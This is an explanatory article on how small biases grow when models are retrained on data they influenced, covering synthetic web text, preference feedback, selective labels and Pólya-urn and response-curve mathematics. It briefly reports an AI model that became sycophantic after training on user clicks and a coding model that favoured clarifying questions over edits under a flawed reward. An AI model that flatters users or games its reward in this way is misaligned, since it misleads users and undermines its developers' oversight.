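# How Small Biases Grow When Models Are Retrained on Data They Influenced

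## How a model's outputs reach its successor's training data

A data feedback loop arises when a machine-learning model helps produce the data that developers use to train a later model. Language models are trained on very large collections of text, and other language models generated a good part of the newest text. Companies collect users' ratings of a chatbot's answers and train the next version on them. A bank that screens loan applicants with a model gets repayment records only for the people it accepts, and has to build its next model from those records. A small quirk of the earlier model, such as giving one answer a little too often, can pass into the later one through any of these routes. Over repeated retraining, the quirk may fade, stay about the same, or grow.

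### One round of the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the process with a model that tags photographs. Developers train it on public photos that people tagged by hand. Some users then let the model tag their new photos while others still tag their own, and both kinds end up online. Later the developers scrape the web again and train an updated model on what they find, which now includes tags from their own earlier model. One pass through these steps is a *round*. In the formal version, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with the latest model's labels to a pool that keeps all earlier examples. If the model regularly tags women doctors as nurses, those tags enter the pool, and the next model learns from them exactly as it learns from the human ones. Taori and Hashimoto cite Google researchers who had already begun to watermark machine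 translations for fear of training their translation model on its own output.

Developers also choose where each training run begins. They can start from the same original model every time, so that only the data carry anything over from one round to the next, or they can keep training the latest model, whose weights also carry over the effects of earlier rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with both methods, and the choice made a large difference when models were trained on preferences.

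### Text that models write

Developers add some model-written text to training data on purpose. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for Trinity Large, a language model from Arcee AI, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Most of this text came from a model rephrasing good web documents, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone, so the content came from the original page and the wording from the model. The full data mix was 20 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about two-fifths of the total, though the technical report does not give the proportion.

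A model's outputs can also enter a later version's training data within a single development project. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a stage of *supervised fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on prompts paired with good answers so that it becomes more likely to give similar ones. Many of those answers came from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. DeepSeek had the checkpoint write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones, sometimes using another DeepSeek model to judge them. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, which left about 600,000 examples. This filtering is a form of *selection*, meaning any step that gives some outputs a better chance than others of entering the next training set.

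Other model-written text arrives through the web, whether or not developers want it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Peripheral sites, which have few links from well-connected domains, account for about four-fifths of the rise. The share on the most central domains was 11.6%.

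Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center arrived at a lower number from the same archive. Their report, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The two studies counted differently. Pew reports the pages that one detection program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors, corrected for their error rates, and left out pages with very little text. Pew's focus on English cannot explain the lower number, since AI text is more common on English pages than on others. Pew also found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This result probably matters more for a feedback loop, because a new crawl adds recent pages to an older one.

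These percentages measure how much text models write, and that text can distort training data because models write differently from people. In Pew's samples of pages from after ChatGPT's release, em dashes, which models use far more than most people, went from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, so a model trained on the newer pages gets about twice as many per word. People also affect the mixture. As Riis (2026) observes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, people decide which machine drafts to publish, and ranking and moderation systems decide which of those stay visible, so web text has already been through selection before any developer filters it.

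### Ratings of a model's answers

Preference feedback carries a model's influence in the form of judgements about its outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods usually include a penalty for moving far from a reference model, which is often the model that training started from. In DPO, the parameter β sets the strength of this penalty.

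People can only judge what a model has already written, and their judgements influence what its successor writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April 2025, three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. No published experiment separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

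In one fast version of this loop, described by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result for regressions and deploys it. At one stage, Composer was not penalised for code it did not write, so training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits. The rate of edits, which the engineers happened to be monitoring, fell steeply until they changed the reward.

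### Records that a model's decisions leave behind

Even a model that neither writes nor rates text can shape its successor's training data, by determining which outcomes are observed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so when it builds its next scoring model, it has outcomes only for applicants whom earlier models accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that repeats this cycle many times. A test on previously accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the borrowers the scoring model chose would default. When the model chose from a representative sample of new applicants, about 21% did. The accepted group included hardly any people from the middle of the population, so neither the training data nor the test could reveal how badly the model handled them.

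*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the same structure in other settings. A court observes whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant, and a hospital has a final diagnosis only for patients it tested. Every record in such a data set may be accurate, but the data are still distorted because some people are missing. When a model rejects a creditworthy applicant, for example, there is no repayment record that could correct the distortion. Deployed models can also change the people they assess, as when applicants rearrange their finances to meet a known threshold.

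### A question with two acceptable answers

These cases all involve several things at once, so a simpler example will help define the terms. Suppose a question has two equally acceptable answers, A and B. The training data contain 1,000 answers, of which 550 are A. The *share* of A, written x, is 0.55. The reference share is 0.50, and the *skew* is the difference between the two, here 5 percentage points. In one *round*, a model trains on these data and answers the question 1,000 times, and its answers go into the next model's training data.

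The size of a skew depends on the reference chosen to measure it. If people on their own give answer A 55% of the time, a developer who wants a model to mirror people will use 55% as the reference and find no skew at that rate. Taori and Hashimoto measure skew relative to the human labels. Roe and colleagues, who study traits such as sycophancy, use the trait score of the first model in the series. They count a change as amplification only if the score rises by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later.

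Under *replacement*, each model is trained on only the latest 1,000 answers. Under *accumulation*, it is trained on all the answers so far, which number 2,000 after one round and 11,000 after ten, so each new batch is a smaller share of the data. Some arrangements fall between the two. Riis's model of public text, for example, replaces a fixed fraction of the documents each time.

If x rises from 0.55 to 0.60 and then to 0.69, this is *amplification* of the skew. If x stays around 0.55, it is *persistence*, which Roe and colleagues call "maintenance". If x falls back towards 0.50, it is *decay*.

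*Lock-in* occurs when early accidents or a small bias have brought a loop to some share and ordinary new data no longer move it away. If a skew merely persists, the first batch of balanced data may correct it. In a locked-in loop, the pool might have grown to a million answers, 64% of them A. Adding a thousand answers from people who split evenly between A and B would lower the share of A by less than two hundredths of a percentage point. Those thousand answers are *outside data*, meaning data whose content the model has not influenced. Lock-in is more severe if B has vanished from the data altogether, because a model that learns only from those data has no examples of B, and further rounds of training on its own output will not bring B back.

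### Exaggeration, compounding and collapse

A model does not have to reproduce the share it trained on. One reason is *sampling temperature*, a setting that developers or users choose when the model generates text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the model draws from its own probabilities unchanged. Lower settings favour whatever was already likelier, and at T = 0 the model always gives its top choice. For a model that has learned the 55% exactly and answers with a single token, the probability of A is

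P(A) = 0.55^(1/T) / (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T)),

which comes to 60% at T = 0.5 and 52.5% at T = 2.

If a model is trained on data in which 55% of answers are A and then answers A 60% of the time, it has amplified the bias in its data, even if no successor is ever trained. Taori and Hashimoto give a more extreme example, in which a set of photos shows twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing visible distinguishes the two. A classifier built to make the fewest errors labels everyone a nurse, whereas a model that samples labels at the observed rate labels two-thirds of them nurses. Preference training can also amplify a bias. If raters favour A in 55% of comparisons, A earns the higher average reward, and without the penalty for departing from the reference model, training would push the model towards always answering A.

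The bias compounds only if the exaggerated answers become training data for another model that also exaggerates. The table shows each round of the two-answer example at T = 0.5, assuming 1,000 new answers per round, perfect learning and no sampling noise.

| Round | Share of A in the data, replacement | Share of A in the data, accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
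| 3 | 83% | 62% |
| 4 | 96% | 64% |

Both columns use the same exaggerating rule, but after four rounds replacement has nearly eliminated B, while accumulation has added nine points to A. A steady supply of balanced outside data would slow A's growth further, and enough of it would reverse that growth. Predicting where the loop will end up therefore takes more than a single measurement of how much a model overstates its data. It requires the response curve, the function that gives the expected share of A among new answers for each current share of A.

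*Model collapse* is a loss of quality or diversity under recursive training, as when rare words and phrasings disappear and the text turns generic. It is often discussed alongside amplification, but either can occur without the other. The share of A could rise from 55% to 96% while the answers stay fluent and varied in every other respect, and a collapsing model could write increasingly dull text while its answers still split 55 to 45. The two coincide when the minority answer is one of the rare forms that disappear. Experimenters who find no collapse may therefore have missed a growing skew, unless they tracked the share of each answer.

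## Neutral copying: the Pólya urn and its random limit

The simplest response curve is f(x) = x. If 60% of the answers in the data are A, each new answer is A with probability 60%, so the model copies the current share and the loop has no tendency to enlarge or shrink a skew. The share still moves because each new answer is random, and under accumulation it settles at a value that cannot be predicted from the starting data. The standard model of this process is Pólya's urn.

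### One ball at a time

An urn contains balls of two colours, standing for answers A and B. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with one new ball of the same colour, and repeats indefinitely. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the scheme in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease, as Renlund recounts in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010). In their model, the more infected patients a doctor has seen, the more likely the next one is to be infected. In a training loop, the urn is the pool of training data, a draw is an answer from a model trained on the whole pool, and the new ball is that answer added to the pool.

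Suppose the urn starts with one A and one B. The first draw is A with probability 1/2. If it is A, the urn then holds two As and one B, and the next draw is A with probability 2/3. The chance of drawing two As is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two Bs is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three As. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that, more generally, every number of As from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely after n draws. An even split is therefore as likely as any other split, even though each draw favours the colour that is ahead.

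The expected share of As, by contrast, never changes. Take an urn with 6 As and 4 Bs. The next ball is an A with probability 0.6, which makes the share 7/11, and a B with probability 0.4, which makes it 6/11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the starting share. In general, if an urn has N balls and a share x of As, the expected number of As after the next draw is xN + x = x(N + 1) out of N + 1 balls, so the expected share is still x.

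Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*. Given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value. A martingale confined to a bounded range, such as a share between 0 and 1, converges with probability 1. In the urn, the share settles because each added ball is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. In an urn of 10 balls with 6 As, drawing a B lowers the share by 5.5 percentage points. In an urn of 10,000 balls, no single draw can move it by more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

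The share converges to a value that differs from run to run. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* plots five simulated runs of 1,000 draws, each starting with one ball of each colour. Every run levels off, and the first few draws largely determine the share at which it does.

### The Beta limit and why it holds

If the urn starts with *a* balls of type A and *b* of type B, the share of A converges to a random number with the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the limit is random, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered the effect, which economists call lock-in.

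The neatest proof begins with the observation that the order of the draws does not affect their probability. From 6 As and 4 Bs, the sequence A, A, B has probability

(6/10) × (7/11) × (4/12),

and the sequence B, A, A has probability

(4/10) × (6/11) × (7/12).

The denominators are the same because the urn always grows by one ball, and the numerators are the same three numbers in a different order. Both products equal about 12.7%. In general, any particular sequence with k As and n − k Bs has probability

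[a(a+1)…(a+k−1) × b(b+1)…(b+n−k−1)] / [(a+b)(a+b+1)…(a+b+n−1)],

which depends only on how many draws gave each colour. Sequences with this property are *exchangeable*.

By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence of As and Bs has the same probabilities as one made by choosing a number P at random once and then repeatedly tossing a coin that lands on A with probability P. The share of A among the tosses tends to P by the law of large numbers, so the share in the urn does too. The distribution of P can be found from the chance that the first k draws are all A. This chance is the average value of P^k for the coin, and a(a+1)…(a+k−1) divided by (a+b)(a+b+1)…(a+b+k−1) for the urn. A Beta(a, b) variable has these same averages for every k, and together they determine the distribution, so P has a Beta(a, b) distribution.

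Suppose an auditor receives a long record of a loop's answers, 70% of them A, without knowing the original data. Independent answers from people with a fixed 70% preference for A could have produced the same record, so no statistical test on the record alone can distinguish a real preference from an accident early in the loop. The original data would help settle the question. Several fresh runs from the same starting pool would also help, because their final shares would differ if the cause was chance.

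### How the starting pool limits early chance

A Beta(a, b) variable has mean m = a/(a + b) and variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Starting with 6 As and 4 Bs, the final share of As therefore has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. B ends ahead in about 25% of runs, even though A started with a majority and the copying was fair. Starting with 600 As and 400 Bs, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation is about 0.015 and the chance that B ends ahead is below one in a billion.

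By the same formula, if the urn starts with N balls, the first n draws account for a fraction n/(N + n) of the final variance. Half of the variance has arisen by the time the urn has doubled in size, and 90% by the time it has grown tenfold. If the urn starts with 10 balls, the first 10 draws contribute as much variance as all later draws combined. If it starts with 1,000, that half comes from the first 1,000 draws, and most of the luck averages out over so many draws. A developer can therefore limit the lasting effect of early chance by building a large pool of original data before the model's answers begin to enter it.

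The effect of an urn's starting size depends on how many balls each draw adds. If every draw adds s balls of the drawn colour, the limit is Beta(a/s, b/s). An urn with 600 As and 400 Bs that gains 100 balls at a time has the same final distribution as one with 6 and 4 that gains one at a time. A data pool could grow in batches like this when people copy a single model-written page onto a hundred websites and a later crawl collects every copy. A few chance events can then decide the final share even in a large pool.

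Unlike a loop with a stable fixed point, a Pólya urn has no tendency to return to its settled share after a disturbance. In a pool of a million answers, 70% of them A, the share stays near 70% only because new answers are few compared with old ones and repeat their proportions. If a developer rebalanced the pool to 50%, the share would stay near 50% for the same reasons.

### A small pull towards one half

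In 1949 Bernard Friedman published a variant with such a fixed point. After each draw, his rule adds s balls of the drawn colour and t balls of the other. Pemantle reports David Freedman's theorem that if s and t are both positive and s is larger, the share converges to one half, whatever the urn contained at the start. This holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other.

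The expected share of A among the new balls explains the result. It is

(sx + t(1 − x)) / (s + t) = 1/2 + ρ(x − 1/2), with ρ = (s − t)/(s + t).

Because ρ is less than 1, the new balls are on average slightly more balanced than the urn. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, an urn that is 60% A receives new balls that are 59.98% A on average. The difference is tiny, but it is always towards one half, whereas random variation in the draws has no preferred direction.

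The theorem does not give the rate of return to balance. According to Pemantle, when s is more than three times t, the difference between the numbers of As and Bs grows like n^ρ after n draws. The total grows like n, so the skew shrinks like n^(−2t/(s+t)). If each draw adds 9 balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, halving the skew takes 32 times as many draws. With 1,000 and 1, it takes about 10^150 times as many, so no real loop governed by that rule would ever get noticeably closer to balance.

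*Limit theorems for stochastic approximation algorithms* (Renlund, 2011) shows that the behaviour changes at s = 3t. When t is larger than a third of s, the pull towards one half is strong enough to erase the effect of early chance draws, leaving random variation that shrinks like 1/√n. When t is smaller than a third of s, the skew is a slowly shrinking power of n times a random factor that converges as the draws continue. Two loops with the same rule can then still differ because of their first few answers, long after both have started to approach one half.

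Friedman's rule can model two kinds of training loop, both of which produce the same expected shares as the rule. In the first, the labelling process records the wrong answer at the same rate for A and B. In the second, the loop copies exactly but takes a fraction 2t/(s + t) of its new data from a balanced outside source. This fraction is 20% for the 9-to-1 rule and 0.2% for the 1,000-to-1 rule.

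Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, consider a loop that is corrected only some of the time. At each step it follows Friedman's rule with probability p and Pólya's with probability 1 − p. They prove that the share converges to one half for every positive p. Their simulations use p = 0.05 and start with one ball of each colour, and Friedman's rule adds one ball of each. Between 2,000 and 20 million draws, the distribution of shares concentrates around one half very slowly, because the expected pull towards one half shrinks a skew by a factor of only about 2.4 over that range.

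### The general two-colour rule

Pólya's and Friedman's rules are special cases of a *replacement matrix*, which specifies how many balls of each colour to add after each possible draw.

| Draw | As to add | Bs to add |
|---|---|---|
| A | s | t |
| B | u | v |

None of the four numbers is negative, and at least one is positive. If the current share of A is x, the expected change in the share at the next draw is roughly g(x) divided by the number of balls in the urn, where

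g(x) = x[s − (s + t)x] + (1 − x)[u − (u + v)x].

The first bracket gives the push after drawing an A, and the second gives the push after drawing a B. The share tends to rise where g is positive and fall where g is negative.

Renlund proves that the share converges with probability 1 for every such matrix, provided the urn starts with balls of each colour. The limit is random only when s = v and t = u = 0, which is Pólya's rule. For every other matrix, the share converges to a single predetermined value where g(x) = 0. If g has two zeros between 0 and 1, the limit is the one where g slopes downwards, because the expected change pushes the share back towards that zero from either side.

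Small copying errors can favor one answer in the long run if they are not symmetric. Suppose a model trained on a pool turns 1% of would-be A answers into B, and 2% of would-be B answers into A. In balls per hundred, the matrix is s = 99, t = 1, u = 2, v = 98, and g(x) = 2 − 3x. The limit is two-thirds A, even if the original data were evenly split or mostly B. When both rows of the matrix have the same total, the limit is u/(t + u), which depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Their size affects only the speed of convergence. Convergence is again very slow here, and the pool has to grow about ten-billion-fold to halve the distance to the limit.

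Selection that favours one colour, however slightly, drives that colour's share to 1. Suppose each draw adds balls only of its own colour, but more for A than for B, so that t = u = 0 and s > v. Then g(x) = (s − v)x(1 − x), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the share of A converges to 1. If v is larger, it converges to 0. A filter that passes 55% of A answers and 50% of B answers has this effect, and so does a rating system that makes users slightly more likely to keep one of them. DeepSeek's practice of keeping only correct answers is an extreme version, with v = 0 for wrong ones. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, finds the same kind of rule in a model of predictive policing and in a model of a learner that chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. He also points out that under unequal weights B balls still enter the urn indefinitely,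 even though their share goes to zero.

How soon such a bias matters depends on the training regime. Take the 55% and 50% filter and an evenly split starting pool. Under accumulation, A reaches 90% only after the pool has grown about 17-billion-fold. Under replacement, each round multiplies the ratio of As to Bs by 1.1, so A reaches about 90% after 23 rounds if each round is large enough for sampling noise to be negligible. The theorem gives the same limit for any difference between s and v, but a developer who keeps all earlier data may never see the pool get close to it.

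The limit is random only when copying is exact, since any error or preference, however small, makes it fixed. Over the lifetime of an actual data pool, however, a nearly neutral loop behaves much like Pólya's urn, because its slight bias acts far too slowly to undo the effect of the first draws.

### What real training changes

Developers retrain after batches of answers, not after each one. Even Cursor, with a new version every five hours, collects a large batch from one version before it trains the next. Within a batch, an early run of As cannot make later answers more likely to be A, because they all come from the same model. Batching therefore reduces the effect of chance. If a pool starts with 600 As and 400 Bs and grows by 1,000 answers per round, the standard deviation of the final share is about 0.012, compared with 0.015 for the urn.

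In the calculation behind that figure, when the pool contains t batches including the original data, the latest batch makes up 1/t of it, so its sampling error adds 1/t² of one batch's variance to the share. If the original data are also a random sample, their error contributes 1, and the total over all rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which equals π²/6, or about 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes the same bound for linear regression, where if every model trains on the original data and all synthetic data so far, its excess test error is at most about 1.645 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow.

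These sums stay finite only because old data remain in the pool. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining as a random walk in which the training sample size determines the length of each step. If each round's data replace the previous round's and the batch size is constant, the steps do not shrink over time. The expected share stays constant, but the actual share cannot settle between 0 and 1. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that a model retrained only on its own latest output ends with all its probability on a single random point. With two answers, the data therefore become all A or all B. Because the share is a martingale, a loop that starts at 60% A has a 60% chance of ending at all A. If each round also includes even a little data from an outside source, the share keeps fluctuating, and its long-run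 average equals the share in that source.

Exact copying is the least realistic of the urn's assumptions. A fitting error shifts the probability of A for every answer in a batch, so a larger batch does not average it out. Decoding settings also change the share of A. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 55% share into 60%. The size of this shift depends on the current share and is zero at 50% and 100%, so a replacement matrix with fixed entries cannot describe it. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the full response curve.

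## The response curve: when a skew fades, persists or grows

In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalised Pólya's urn by letting the next ball be A with probability f(x), where x is the current share of A and f can be almost any function. Pólya's urn is the case f(x) = x. In a training loop, f covers every step between the current training data and the next additions: what the model learns, how it samples its answers, and which answers raters, filters or publishers let through. The share of A tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal f(x) = x, because new data there contain a larger share of A than old data, and it tends to fall where the curve is below. The curve meets the diagonal at the fixed points, and most of the theory is about which fixed points a loop can end at and how long it takes to reach them.

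### Small steps towards the curve

Suppose a pool holds n answers and a share x of them are A. Count the next answer as 1 if it is A and 0 if it is B, so that the new share is (nx + answer)/(n + 1). Splitting the answer into its expected value f(x) and a random remainder gives

new x = x + [f(x) − x + noise] / (n + 1).

The noise averages zero and has variance f(x)(1 − f(x)). If a pool of 1,000 answers is 55% A and the model gives A 60% of the time, one more answer raises A's share by 0.005 percentage points on average. The noise in that step is about ten times as large, but most of it cancels out over thousands of answers.

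Mathematicians call a process of this form a *stochastic approximation*. It goes back to a 1951 method by Robbins and Monro for finding where an unknown function takes a given value when every measurement is noisy. Their method uses the latest measurement to choose the direction of each step, and the steps shrink over time. Steps of size 1/n have an infinite sum, so a steady push can move the share any distance, however late it begins. The sum of their squares is finite, so the noise from all future steps adds up to a finite total.

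Without the noise, the share follows a differential equation. Adding a few answers changes x by the gap f(x) − x times the proportional growth of the pool, so

dx/dt = f(x) − x, with t = ln n.

Time in this equation is the logarithm of the amount of data. If the starting share is the same, growing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 answers changes the share as much as growing it from one million to ten million.

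Pemantle shows that if f is continuous, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point. If the curve is above the diagonal by at least some fixed amount throughout a range of shares, the total remaining noise eventually becomes too small to carry the share back down across that range, while the upward steps still add up to infinity. The share must therefore leave at the top and stay out. The same argument works in ranges where the curve is below the diagonal, so the share can settle only at a fixed point. With three or more answers, the result can fail because the shares move in a plane or a larger space and may cycle.

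Under replacement, if each batch is large enough for noise to be negligible, the share moves all the way from x to f(x) each round instead of part of the way. Both regimes have the same fixed points.

### The slope test

Close to a fixed point x\*, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line with some slope b. If the pool is d above x\*, new answers are about bd above it. Suppose the pool is 10 points above x\*. With a slope of 0.9, new answers are only 9 points above x\*, so the pool moves back toward it, while with a slope of 1.2 they are 12 points above and the pool moves further away. A fixed point is therefore stable if the slope there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1.

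Steep negative slopes are an exception under replacement. They arise when a loop favours whichever answer is rarer. If the slope is −1.2, a share 10 points above the fixed point moves to 12 points below it, then to 14.4 above. Under accumulation, the steps are too small for the overshooting to last, so any negative slope is stable.

The test concerns distance from the fixed point, which may differ from the reference share. Suppose f(x) = 0.07 + 0.9x, which has a slope of 0.9 everywhere and a fixed point at 70%. If a developer wants an even split and the data start at 55% A, the skew grows from 5 points to 20 and then stops, even though the loop's only fixed point is stable. The skew would reach the same 20 points from any starting share, so early accidents don't affect the long-run outcome. They can determine it only if the loop has more than one share at which it can settle.

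A slope of exactly 1 does not determine whether a skew fades, persists or grows. In Pólya's urn, the slope is 1 everywhere and every share is a fixed point. A curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it, at a *touchpoint*. If the curve is below the diagonal on both sides, shares above the touchpoint fall towards it and shares below it fall away. Renlund proves that a share can converge to a touchpoint from the stable side as long as the curve does not approach the diagonal too steeply, a condition that smooth curves always meet.

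### Noise and unstable balance

If a pool is split exactly evenly and the curve crosses the diagonal at 50% with a slope of 1.2, the expected change is zero, so without noise the pool would stay balanced forever. Pemantle proved that, with noise, the share has zero probability of converging to a fixed point p between 0 and 1 if two conditions hold near p. The expected change must point away from p on both sides, and the average upward and downward parts of the noise must both stay between two positive, finite bounds. The noise condition holds automatically when answers enter the pool one at a time, because near p the next answer can always be either A or B.

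The proof starts from a pool of n answers, where later noise will move the share a distance of order 1/√n from p with probability at least one half. The curve then pushes the share further from p, so only noise could bring it back. Because all the noise after that point also totals only order 1/√n, there is a fixed positive chance that the share never returns. The chance of never settling at p is therefore at least some fixed positive number however large the pool has grown, which is possible only if the share is certain not to settle there.

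The noise disappears at 0% and 100%, so the ends of the range need separate treatment. Renlund considers the case where A is rare but not absent. If the curve is above the diagonal near zero, the share of A does not converge to zero, provided that the number of As grows without limit and that both the noise and the gap shrink fast enough near zero.

Each stable fixed point, by contrast, has a positive chance of being the final share, unless the starting data put it out of reach. For example, if f(x) = 0 for every share x up to 50%, a pool that starts with a minority of As receives only Bs, so its share of As cannot reach a stable point above 50%.

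### A straight line

The linear rule f(x) = a + bx has its fixed point at a/(1 − b). Friedman's urn is an example, with b = ρ and a fixed point at 50%. Franchini solves the differential equation for it:

x(n) − x\* = (x₀ − x\*) (n₀/n)^(1−b),

where x₀ is the share when the pool had n₀ answers. Because f(x) must stay between 0 and 1, a straight line cannot have a slope above 1 across the whole range. Linear loops therefore have either a single stable fixed point or, if b = 1, Pólya's neutral copying. To get an unstable point with stable points on either side, the curve has to bend.

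### Following the majority of three

A model of competing products by Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, which Franchini analyses as an urn, has such a curve. Each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. With probability p the customer buys what the majority of the three bought, and otherwise buys the other product. At least two of the three chose A with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which equals 3x² − 2x³, so

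f(x) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³).

A training loop would follow the same curve if a developer had a model answer each question three times and kept the majority answer, but recorded the opposite answer for a fraction 1 − p of the questions.

The slope at 50% is 3(2p − 1)/2, which passes 1 at p = 5/6. Above that value, balance is unstable and two stable shares appear on either side of it, at

x = ½ [1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))].

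| p | Slope at 50% | Stable shares of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 1.05 | 31% or 69% |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 15% or 85% |
| 0.95 | 1.35 | 6% or 94% |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0% or 100% |

The rule treats A and B identically, but when p is above 5/6 one of them ends with a lasting majority. A small change in p can turn a loop that corrects every skew into one that sustains a skew of 19 points. At p = 0.9 the slope at the two outer points is 0.6, so small disturbances there shrink. The minority answer keeps a share of about 15% because some customers still go against their sample. The minority answer disappears only at p = 1, where Pemantle's theorem rules out an even split and the share must converge to 0 or 1.

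Researchers have also measured response curves in people. Franchini reviews experiments by van de Rijt in which participants answered questions after seeing how many others had chosen each answer. In one version, about 3,500 participants saw counts that began with an artificial lead for one answer, roughly 110 to 10. Imitation alone does not produce lock-in, since less appealing answers could lose such a lead even where popularity attracted further choices. This is possible because the curve can rise with popularity and still be below the diagonal.

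Gelastopoulos and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, add a jump of size M to the response curve at 50% to represent the extra appeal of being the more popular option. Suppose that without the jump, a fraction (1 − d)/2 of people would choose the less appealing option when both are equally popular. Just above 50%, the jump raises this fraction to (1 − d + M)/2. If M is larger than d, the curve is above the diagonal there, and the less appealing option can keep a majority once it has one.

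### Powers and monopoly

The power rule is

f(x) = x^q / (x^q + (1 − x)^q),

which raises the odds of A to the power q. Its slope at 50% is q. If q is below 1, the share returns to balance, and if q is above 1, balance is unstable and the only stable shares are 0% and 100%. Sampling at temperature T follows this rule with q = 1/T, which is why the two-answer example at T = 0.5 went from 55% to 96% in four rounds of replacement.

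Under accumulation, a power q above 1 leads to monopoly, meaning that with probability 1, all new answers are the same after some point. Suppose B has k copies in a pool of n answers. The chance that the next answer is B is about (k/n)^q. If q is above 1, these chances have a finite sum as n grows, so B may never be drawn again, and eventually this happens to one of the two answers. If q = 1, the sum is infinite and another B always arrives eventually. Franchini describes a use of this rule in biology, where Khanin and Khanin model the branches of a young nerve cell competing to grow until one branch takes all further growth.

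A preference for one answer shifts the stable share when q is below 1 and the unstable point when q is above 1. Suppose a filter passes A answers 10% more often than B answers, which multiplies the odds of A by 1.1. With q = 0.8, the preference moves the stable share from 50% to 62%. With q = 1.25, it moves the unstable point from 50% to 41%. A's final share is then either 0% or 100% regardless of the size of the preference, but A can reach 100% from a starting share as low as 41%.

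### Speed under accumulation and replacement

Under the linear rule, a deviation from a fixed point changes in proportion to n^(b−1) as an accumulating pool grows. The same is true of any smooth curve while the deviation is small. Under replacement, each round multiplies the deviation by b. If the slope b is positive, a skew therefore fades, persists or grows in both regimes alike, but how soon the change matters can differ enormously.

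| Slope | Change in the deviation | Growth of the pool needed, accumulation | Rounds needed, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 4-fold | 1 |
| 0.9 | halves | about 1,000-fold | 7 |
| 0.99 | halves | about 10³⁰-fold | 69 |
| 1.1 | doubles | about 1,000-fold | 7 |
| 1.25 | doubles | 16-fold | 3 |
| 2 | doubles | 2-fold | 1 |

The accumulation column assumes that each batch is small compared with the pool. If every round instead adds as many answers as the original pool held, the skew changes a little more slowly. With a slope of 1.25, it takes 25 rounds to double, by which time the pool is 26 times its original size.

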